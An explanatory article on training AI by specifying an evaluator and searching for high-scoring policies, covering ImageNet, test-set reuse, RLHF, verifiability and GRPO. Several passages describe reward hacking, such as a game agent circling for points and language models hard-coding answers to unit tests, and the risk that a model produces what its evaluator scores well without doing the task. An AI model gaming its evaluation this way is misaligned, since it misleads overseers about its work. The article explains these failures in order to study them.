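# Specifying an evaluation and searching for a policy that scores well on it: why it works and where it fails

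## The three steps: a space of candidates, an evaluation and a search

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. Engineers write a procedure that scores candidate programs, and an automatic process then adjusts a candidate, often billions of numbers at a time, until it scores well. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots are all made with some version of this method. Engineers can build such a system and measure its performance without knowing how it works inside.

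Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, set the method out as three steps in June 2020, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*:

1. Define a *hypothesis space*, a set of candidate policies broad enough that at least one of them probably meets the requirements. A *policy* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs or actions. Here it is usually a neural network, and the hypothesis space contains every possible setting of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights.
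2. Set up an *evaluator*, which gives a policy or its outputs a number, the *score*. Labelled data can serve as the evaluator, and so can a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model.
3. Run a *search*, meaning any automatic process that finds a high-scoring policy in the space.

Flint explains that this approach is appealing because people can often specify a reasonable evaluation even when they have no idea how to design a solution from first principles.

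### A cat-or-dog classifier

Flint's illustration is a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. In 2007, *Asirra*, by Elson, Douceur and colleagues, proposed using this task to keep bots out of websites because it looked hard for a computer. The user had to pick out the cats among 12 photographs, and people did this correctly 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The photographs came from Petfinder, a site for rehoming pets, and people at animal shelters had already sorted some three million of them into cats and dogs. According to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *cats vs dogs*, computer-vision experts in an informal poll thought even 60% accuracy would be difficult without a major advance.

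Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, later ran a competition on a subset of these photographs. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* puts the training set at 25,000 images. Suppose an engineer sets aside 5,000 of them and works with the remaining $N = 20{,}000$.

The first step is to choose a hypothesis space, the set of candidate policies. Each photograph is a grid of pixel values, $x$. The engineer picks a network layout, which fixes how the pixel values combine with the weights $w$ to produce a number $f_w(x)$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Each setting of $w$ is a different policy. Nearly all of them are useless, and a network with random weights does about as well as a coin flip, but the engineer is betting that a good setting exists.

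The evaluator is the set of labels plus a formula. Write $y_i = 1$ if photograph $i$ shows a dog and $y_i = 0$ if it shows a cat. The usual formula is the average loss

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log f_w(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-f_w(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Loss is the score with its sign reversed, so a low loss means a high score. For a photograph of a dog, an output of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, an output of 0.6 gives 0.51, and an output of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Choosing weights to minimise average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation. *Classification Fundamentals*, a set of MIT course notes, describes it as a leading paradigm for training classifiers.

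The search is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the average loss rises as that weight rises. One step of the search is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In words: work out which direction makes the loss worse, and move every weight a little the other way. If one weight stands at 0.80, its entry in the gradient is 0.3 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the step takes that weight to 0.77. All the others move at the same time, each by its own amount. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of photographs and repeats the step many thousands of times.

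Finally, in the held-out test, the engineer runs the finished network on the 5,000 photographs not used in training and counts the mistakes. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data like this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The test sample must not be used for anything else, including choosing settings such as $\eta$. Otherwise, as MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* explains, its error rate no longer estimates the error on new photographs.

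The method did much better than the experts had guessed. Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* describes a classifier trained on colour and texture features that was 82.7% accurate, enough to pass a 12-photograph challenge 10.3% of the time. In 2014 Pierre Sermanet won the Kaggle contest with a deep neural network that was 98.9% accurate (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, 2014). If its mistakes were independent, that network would have passed the same challenge about 88% of the time.

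### The score stands in for what people want

Stripped of cats and dogs, the method is to choose $w$ so as to maximise an expected score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes down two quantities that are easy to run together. Let $\pi_w$ be the policy with weights $w$, let $x$ be an input drawn from some range of tasks $\mathcal{D}$, and let $y$ be the policy's output. Then

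$$\hat J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big], \qquad J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\hat R$ is the score the evaluator gives, and $R$ is how good the output is for its intended purpose. The search maximises $\hat J$, but the people running it care about $J$. A measurable quantity used in place of the real aim is called a *proxy*. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes the true reward as "the hypothetical reward function that we would be happy to optimize". It is hypothetical because usually nobody can write $R$ down.

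Even the cat-or-dog classifier is trained on proxies. Its builder wants correct answers, but the share of correct answers is a poor target for gradient descent because a tiny change in one weight usually doesn't change how any photograph is classified, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The builder therefore uses the logarithmic loss, which does have a slope. The labels are also a proxy for which animals are in the photographs, and somebody at a shelter will occasionally have clicked the wrong box. These proxies do little harm here because they stay close to the builder's aim.

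A policy can also get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which is called *reward hacking*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the examples of an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race, and of language models that hard-code the answers unit tests expect instead of writing general code. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* counts only behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Wahi objects that this misses exploits that exist before any optimisation starts and exploits that raise the score without changing the quality of the work. The wider definition is more useful here.

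An imperfect proxy does not have to lead to hacking. If an evaluator scores every output exactly five points too high, it still ranks the outputs correctly, and choosing the top-scoring one does no damage. On Wahi's analysis, hacking depends on whether the evaluator's errors favour outputs that the search can reach.

Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Testing on new examples exposes overfitting but may not expose reward hacking, because a policy that exploits the evaluator can keep doing so on new inputs as long as the same evaluator scores them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that under over-optimisation the model does improve on the proxy metric, but the proxy "was never quite right".

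### The same steps in four kinds of training

Training the cat-or-dog classifier is an example of supervised learning. Much of the rest of machine learning, including the training of chatbots, uses the same three steps with a different evaluator or search.

| Method | Candidates | Evaluator | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Settings of a network's weights | Labelled data | Gradient descent on the average loss |
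| Reinforcement learning | Settings of the weights of a policy that acts | A reward function, often part of a game or simulator | Trial and error, with updates that make well-rewarded actions likelier |
| Training on human ratings | Settings of a pretrained language model's weights | A reward model fitted to human comparisons | Reinforcement learning |
| Best-of-n sampling | n responses from one fixed model | A reward model, or a check for correctness | Draw n responses, score them, keep the top one |

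In reinforcement learning, the policy gives a probability to each action in each situation, and the evaluator returns a score called the reward, but nobody supplies the right answer. Lambert uses a thermostat as the simplest case. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Switching the heater on when the room is cold earns more reward, so over many trials the policy settles on doing that. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\big]$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

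Training on human ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, exists because no one has a formula for a helpful answer and careful human judgement is expensive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this as the company's reason for training a second model, the reward model, to predict what people prefer. The three steps therefore run twice. In the first run, the candidates are settings of the reward model's weights, and the evaluator is a set of human choices between pairs of answers. In the second, the reward model is the evaluator and the search adjusts the language model. So the reward model is itself a product of search, and its builders understand its inner workings no better than those of the language model it scores.

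According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model behind the early standard recipe, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. This kind of training usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from the starting model. Later recipes added rewards for results that a program can check, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. By 2026, some developers were training several specialist models and then merging them. The Chinese lab Moonshot used nine for Kimi K3, according to Lambert.

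*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-n sampling as drawing several responses to the same prompt independently, computing a reward for each, and returning the one with the highest reward. The model's weights don't change. According to Lambert, related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on a query. If each response from a model has a 1% chance of being a correct proof, a hundred draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one, but the evaluator still has to pick it out.

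### What "black-box" means here

The term "black box" can mislead because, in the mathematics of optimisation, it often describes methods that work without gradients, and gradient descent uses them. The computer also has every weight in memory and changes all of them at each step.

The approach is black-box in Flint's sense because nobody specifies or checks how the policy reaches its answers. In the formula for the average loss, the weights appear only through the outputs $f_w(x_i)$. Two networks that give the same outputs on all 20,000 photographs therefore get the same score, even if one depends on the shape of ears and muzzles and the other on some feature of shelter photography that happens to correlate with cats.

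Wahi describes the weights as "available but hard to interpret", and contrasts them with the written instructions given to a language model, which engineers now also search over. A person can read an instruction that a search has produced, but may still be surprised by its effect on the model's behaviour.

An engineer designs an air conditioner by starting from what a compressor, a refrigerant and a fan each do, not by generating thousands of assorted machines and keeping the one that cools the room best. The engineer can then explain from the parts why the whole should work.

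### Flint's claim and what people dispute

Flint was replying to *Inaccessible Information* (2020), an essay by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano wrote about a narrower subject, facts that a model may use but that people can neither check nor reliably train it to report. Flint read the essay as "a fairly general and compelling knock-down" of the whole approach of building an evaluation and relying on search. The approach works for telling cats from dogs, and Flint grants that it has been useful across much of the economy. But Flint argues that evaluation itself becomes very difficult for sophisticated systems. To know whether a model is honest, for instance, people would have to look inside it and understand how it works.

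Flint softened this strong conclusion in the comments, conceding that it was not yet clear that the obstacles were insurmountable. Christiano called the reply a great summary but drew a different lesson from it. He answered that design had succeeded in other fields, but that search was beating it badly in AI, where there was no record of competitive designs to imitate.

Their disagreement has since split into several. An important one is whether checking a solution stays easier than producing one when the solution is a large program or a piece of research, and how far AI assistance can help the people who do the checking. Researchers also disagree about how much damage a more powerful search does when the evaluator has flaws, and whether correcting those flaws is enough. A model with a high score may be doing the task, or it may be producing whatever the evaluator will score highly, and the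 two can look the same on the examples that anyone has checked. If outputs can't distinguish them, researchers would have to read the model's internal workings or go back to design, and people disagree about whether either can keep pace with search. Christiano expected to fall back on design if search came to look hopeless enough, and hoped that by then there would be much harder evidence, enough to persuade others to switch too.

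## Why the method works for image classification

People who disagree about how widely the method applies still agree that it works for recognising objects in photographs. Engineers had spent years designing features for that task by hand, but within about two years trained networks had overtaken the programs that used them. The change was visible in the results of an annual contest that scored both kinds of program on the same test.

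### How trained networks overtook hand-built features

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted into categories. Each year from 2010, the organisers gave every team about 1.2 million training photographs from 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" or "water bottle". A program could guess up to five categories for each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of its guesses matched the label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

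The 2010 winners, from NEC, used two kinds of hand-designed measurement. One summarises the directions of the edges in a small patch of the image, and the other records which neighbouring pixels are brighter than a central one. Their software encoded these measurements as a long list of numbers, and a search then fitted a classifier to the list. In 2012 a University of Toronto team instead trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels. AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. This was no better than the previous year's winner, although the organisers had replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds between the two contests.

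By 2014 almost every team was using networks of this type. The figures below for years up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-built | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | Hand-built | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Trained | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Trained | 11.7% |
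| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Trained | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Trained | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Trained | 2.25% |

The organisers retired the classification track after 2017, but ImageNet is still the standard dataset for training and testing vision models, according to *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026).

People stopped designing the visual features that the program uses to tell one object from another. They still chose the number and type of layers, and much of the progress after 2012 came from better choices.

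Some people called the 2015 result superhuman, but the human error rate used in that comparison comes mostly from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on 500 photographs and then label 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. About three in five of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species, or from not knowing that a category was on the list. A machine trained on a thousand labelled examples of each category has an advantage in avoiding such mistakes.

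### What a held-out test guarantees

Engineers trusted these numbers without knowing how the networks worked, and there is a mathematical reason they could. Suppose a classifier mislabels an unknown fraction $p$ of all the photographs it will ever be given, and we draw $n$ test photographs independently from that population. Let $Z_i = 1$ if the classifier mislabels photograph $i$ and $Z_i = 0$ otherwise. The measured error rate $\hat p$ is the average of the $Z_i$. How far can $\hat p$ be from $p$?

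Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. For any $t > 0$ and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-tn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(Z_i-p)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-tn\varepsilon + nt^2/8}.$$

The first step is Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its average), together with the independence of the photographs. The second uses a standard lemma: if a quantity $X$ has mean zero and can only vary within an interval of length 1, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}] \le e^{t^2/8}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers mistakes in the other direction, so

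$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

ImageNet has a public set of 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers generally use as their test. Putting $n = 50{,}000$ and setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.006.$$

With 95% confidence, then, the measured accuracy of one model is within about 0.6 percentage points of its true accuracy.

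Testing many models costs surprisingly little. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance, the chance that the test misleads about at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which is about 1.3 points for a million models and 1.8 points for a trillion. It grows so slowly because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

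This derivation doesn't use the policy's weights, so the guarantee is the same for AlexNet, a table of memorised answers or a coin flip. Nobody has to understand a policy to measure its average performance, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

But the guarantee depends on assumptions, three of which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: the test data must be independent of the models, the examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The first fails as soon as a team changes its model in response to a test score, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains. The second means that the score predicts how the classifier will do later only if the test photographs are like the ones it will be given then. Fifty thousand examples are plenty to meet the third.

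Using test scores to build a new program can greatly inflate that program's own score. On a test with two classes and 50,000 photographs, someone could submit 10,000 programs that each assign labels at random, reverse the labels of every program that scored below 50%, and then take a majority vote of all 10,000 on each photograph. The vote would score about 64% on the test but would still be right only half the time on new photographs. For 10,000 programs fixed in advance, the margin of error would have been 1.1 points.

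### Researchers reused the test for years

Statistics textbooks advise leaving the test data unused until the end of a project. But machine learning researchers often evaluate models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. With ImageNet, researchers tried an idea, checked the score, adjusted the network and checked again. This reuse could have badly inflated published accuracies.

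In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar period of uploads. They hired workers on the same online labour market and gave them nearly the same instructions. At least ten workers judged whether each candidate showed a given category, and the share who said it did is the photograph's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies in each category to those of the original set and checked the labels by hand. The final set had 10,000 photographs, ten per category.

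Every model had lower top-1 accuracy, which allows a single guess, on the new test, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's loss in top-5 accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Write $L_S$ for a model's error on the old test and $L_{S'}$ for its error on the new one. Let $L_{\mathcal D}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ be its true error rates on the two populations of photographs from which the tests came. Then

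$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal D}) + (L_{\mathcal D} - L_{\mathcal D'}) + (L_{\mathcal D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the error caused by reusing the old test. The middle one is the effect of any difference between the two populations. The last is chance in drawing the new sample, which amounts to about one point with 10,000 photographs.

If reuse were to blame, recent models should have lost the most, because their builders had the most feedback from the old test. The opposite happened. Across the whole range the results lie close to a straight line,

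$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed either.

Only the middle bracket remains, and a further experiment supports it. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using photographs that more of the workers had marked.

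| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Marked by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often marked in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, but accuracy varies by 14 points between them, so the models were evidently sensitive to how clear an example each photograph was. The matching may also have been imperfect. With only about ten votes per photograph, some unclear ones will have received a high share by luck.

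This is good evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which higher test scores no longer reflect real improvement. But as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, their data would look the same if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount.

There are two suggested explanations for why reusing the test set did so little harm. One is that researchers ignore small changes in the score. They publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so most test results never influence anyone else. Barocas and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Ladder that formalizes this habit. It reports a new score only when the score beats the old record by some margin, and its record provably stays accurate. The other explanation is that the models were never very different from one another. They all came from similar training on the same photographs,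 and nobody was combining random guessers to attack the test. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

They think the drops cast doubt on the broader idea that black-box training on independent draws from a single distribution will yield classifiers that people can rely on. That is close to Flint's worry, but it goes somewhat beyond the data, because the classifiers remained useful on the new photographs and the better ones still did better. The experiment undermines the habit of quoting accuracy as a property of the classifier alone, since accuracy also depends on how somebody chose the photographs.

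### Rankings replicate and accuracies do not

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers broke the rules that were supposed to make a test valid, and the field progressed anyway. Hardt argues that benchmarks work because their useful result is the ranking of the models, which carries over to other data much better than the scores do.

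Recht and colleagues deliberately made their new test similar to the old one, so it could only show this for a small change. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a large change. They built a dataset with the same dimensions as ImageNet, 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, and made nearly everything else different. The categories don't overlap with ImageNet's, and the images come from a general crawl of the web. Software labelled the images instead of people, assigning an image to a category if its caption resembled the category's dictionary definition, so the labels are noisy.

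Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from the ImageNet era, including AlexNet, from scratch on the new data, with the same tuning budget. The networks ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were far lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the relative gains were nearly the same, with the best network about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

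It may seem odd that noisy labels can rank models correctly, but a short calculation shows how. Take two classes, and suppose each label is wrong with probability $q$, whatever the photograph and whatever the classifier's answer. A classifier with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)\,a.$$

If a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the label errors are unrelated to the classifiers' errors, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 74% and 68%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk, but the order is right. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved a stronger result, that collecting just one label per example is best for ranking when annotators are unreliable and the budget is fixed.

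ImageNot shows that a network design that won on ImageNet would probably have won on another large collection of images. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every network again, so their result can't show that a particular trained network will perform well on new data. Someone about to deploy a classifier needs to know how often it will be wrong, and they can't learn that from a ranking.

### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

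Accuracy can fall much further than it did in the Recht experiment. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, on four test sets. The network classifies 69.8% of images correctly on the ordinary ImageNet test and 57.3% on the rebuilt one. Its accuracy is 26.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds, and 20.2% on sketches, which *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) describes as free of colour and texture.

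Part of the reason is that classifiers use shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data at hand without being part of what the label means. Barocas and colleagues retell a story they call apocryphal about a program that could apparently tell Russian tanks from American ones. The Russian tanks had been photographed on a cloudy day and the American tanks on a sunny one, and the program had learned to distinguish the weather. A held-out test wouldn't have caught this, because the test photographs would have come from the same two days.

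*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports an experiment with composites that put objects from some photographs onto backgrounds from others. A classifier that used only the object would do equally well on any background. On a fresh set of 800 objects and 800 backgrounds, a pairing already known to be hard lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points compared with random pairings, with a lower bound of 4.8 points. The drop also appeared among 15 classifiers whose documentation listed ImageNet as their only training data. Because the same pairing lowered accuracy for many networks and on new images, the classifiers seem to share a reliance on the background. The effect is moderate, though, so most of what these networks use seems to belong to the object.

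Adversarial examples expose a different weakness. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets them wrong. The attacker can use the same mathematics as the training. In training, the search holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value $j$. If the attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, the total rise is approximately

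$$\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}|g_j|.$$

A random change of the same size has a typical effect of only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, because most of the contributions cancel. If the $g_j$ are all about equally large, the deliberate change is $\sqrt d$ times as effective. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the factor is nearly 400. A deliberate change too faint to notice can therefore alter the answer, while random noise of the same strength does very little. Recht and colleagues note that models withstand random disturbances much better than finely tuned disturbances.

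None of this contradicts Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns the average over photographs chosen independently of the model, whereas an attacker examines the model before choosing the input. Test sets can also be made from unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ResNet-18 classifies 1.1% of one such set correctly. The score is low partly because of how the photographs were selected, but they are ordinary pictures of objects such as candles.

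The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the computer searches for a small harmful change to the training photographs, then trains the network on the changed versions with their correct labels. This protects against the kinds of change covered in training but may not do much else. When Recht and colleagues tested a standard robust model on their rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, the model lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary model of the same quality would have. Research on adversarial training was still active in 2026. *SORA* (2026), for example, describes a faster form of it, with experiments that include a 100-class version of ImageNet.

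### What made the task suitable

Image classification had several advantages that other tasks may lack.

1. People can label examples cheaply, and they mostly agree. ImageNet's organisers didn't ask workers to choose among 1,000 categories. They used search engines to find candidates for a category, gave the workers a definition and asked which photographs fitted it. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part, according to Barocas and colleagues. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the resulting test labels, they found five errors. Checking a proposed label was much easier than producing one. Untrained people found it extremely difficult to name the right category unaided.

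2. The score is close to what people want. The contest organisers tried three measures of error, including one that treats confusing two dog breeds as less serious than confusing a dog with a ship, and all three put the entries in the same order. The fit isn't perfect, because a photograph may show several objects and have only one label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models with a more careful set of labels and found that several already matched it better than the original labels did. For those models, a higher score on the original labels was no longer a reliable sign of improvement.

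3. The classifier can't influence its labels or its test. People took and labelled the photographs without any involvement from the classifier that is on trial. Its answer goes to a program that compares it with a stored label, so a persuasive wrong answer earns nothing.

4. Errors are separate and bounded. A mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph, and no mistake counts for more than one. The average is then a reasonable summary. It would be a poor one if a rare mistake could be ruinous, because even a perfect run on 50,000 photographs shows only, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 17,000.

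5. Use resembles testing. This was the least secure of the advantages even for photographs, as the rebuilt test and ObjectNet show. Barocas and colleagues think it reasonable to deploy a digit reader straight from its benchmark, but not an ImageNet classifier without some adaptation to its new setting. Cheap labels help here, since whoever deploys a classifier can collect photographs from the place where it will work and test it again.

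Hardt argues that language models have already lost some of this. Their training data covers so much of the internet that nobody can be sure which test questions it included, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Language models also perform many tasks, and combining the results into one ranking introduces the paradoxes of voting. For example, adding a weak model to the comparison can change which strong model ranks first. The problem Hardt considers existential is that models are overtaking the people who would have to grade them. Another model can act as the judge, but when the new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias is worth no more than doubling the number of correct labels that people supply.

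## The case for the method: what can be checked can be trained

Flint doubts that people can evaluate sophisticated systems well enough to rely on search. Many people who build AI start from the method's successes instead. Computers can check the results of a great deal of useful work, and training on such work has tended to produce models that do it well. On this view, engineers can often recreate, for other tasks, the conditions that made image classification easy.

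### Karpathy on verifiability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this argument in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*. To predict in 1980 which jobs computers would change, he argues, you would have asked whether the work followed fixed rules that someone could write down, as typing and bookkeeping did. Programmers wrote those rules by hand. Now they can also specify an objective, such as classification accuracy or a reward function, and use gradient descent to search the space of programs for a neural network that does well on it. He concludes that the best predictor of AI progress on a task is whether anyone can verify the results.

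Karpathy thinks of this as the extent to which an AI can practise. The environment it practises in has to be:

- *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start from the beginning;
- *efficient*, so that the model can make a great many attempts;
- *rewardable*, so that an automatic process can score each attempt.

A mathematics problem with a known answer meets all three requirements, but negotiating a merger meets none of them, because the companies won't restart the talks thousands of times and nobody has a program that scores the deal.

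### Wei's verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) develops the same idea in more detail. Wei, an AI researcher, begins by comparing the work of solving a task with the work of checking a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. For other tasks, checking takes about as long as solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Sometimes checking is harder. It can take longer to check every fact in an essay than to write it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

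Under verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He offers no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" is loose, but he lists five properties that make a task easier to train on. The table shows how they apply to a competition problem with a known answer and to the diet.

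| Property | Competition problem with an answer key | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people weigh health outcomes differently |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | No, each trial needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer | No, people differ and don't stick to diets |
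| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by how good they are | No, an answer is right or wrong | Yes |

Wei points out that averaging right-or-wrong scores over many examples produces a continuous measure, so the property missing from the middle column is less of a problem than it looks.

The law is more useful because people can often make a task easier to verify with some preparation. A competition problem that is hard to mark from scratch becomes trivial to mark with an answer key. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but someone who has written thorough test cases can run them on any number of programs. Preparation doesn't always help this much. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, the checker can compare some answers against a list of famous ones but still has to look up the rest.

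Wei explains the law by arguing that networks learn most when they can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information about what worked. As evidence, he says that most proposed AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. This supports the claim that checkable tasks can be learned through training, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to check. As Wei acknowledges, benchmarks for those tasks rarely become popular, so there are few to compare with. The prediction is also hard to refute, since its defenders could always say that an unsolved task was impossible.

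### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

An answer key tells the computer which answers are right but doesn't show how to reach them. *Group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, is a widely used way of turning that limited information into training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. It works as follows:

1. Take a question with a known answer. The current model writes a group of $G$ attempts, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random.
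2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The computer works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. This is its *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Gradient steps adjust the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
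5. The updated model goes on to new questions.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The total push up, $2 \times 1.73$, equals the total push down, $6 \times 0.58$, apart from rounding.

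If a fraction $p$ of the attempts at a question are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A correct attempt therefore gets $+2.65$ if it is the only success in eight, but only $+0.38$ if seven of the eight succeed, so rare successes on hard questions change the model most.

If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. So the model can learn from a question only if it already solves it occasionally. If it has a 1% chance of solving a question, a group of 16 attempts will include a success about 15% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, training on that question won't help.

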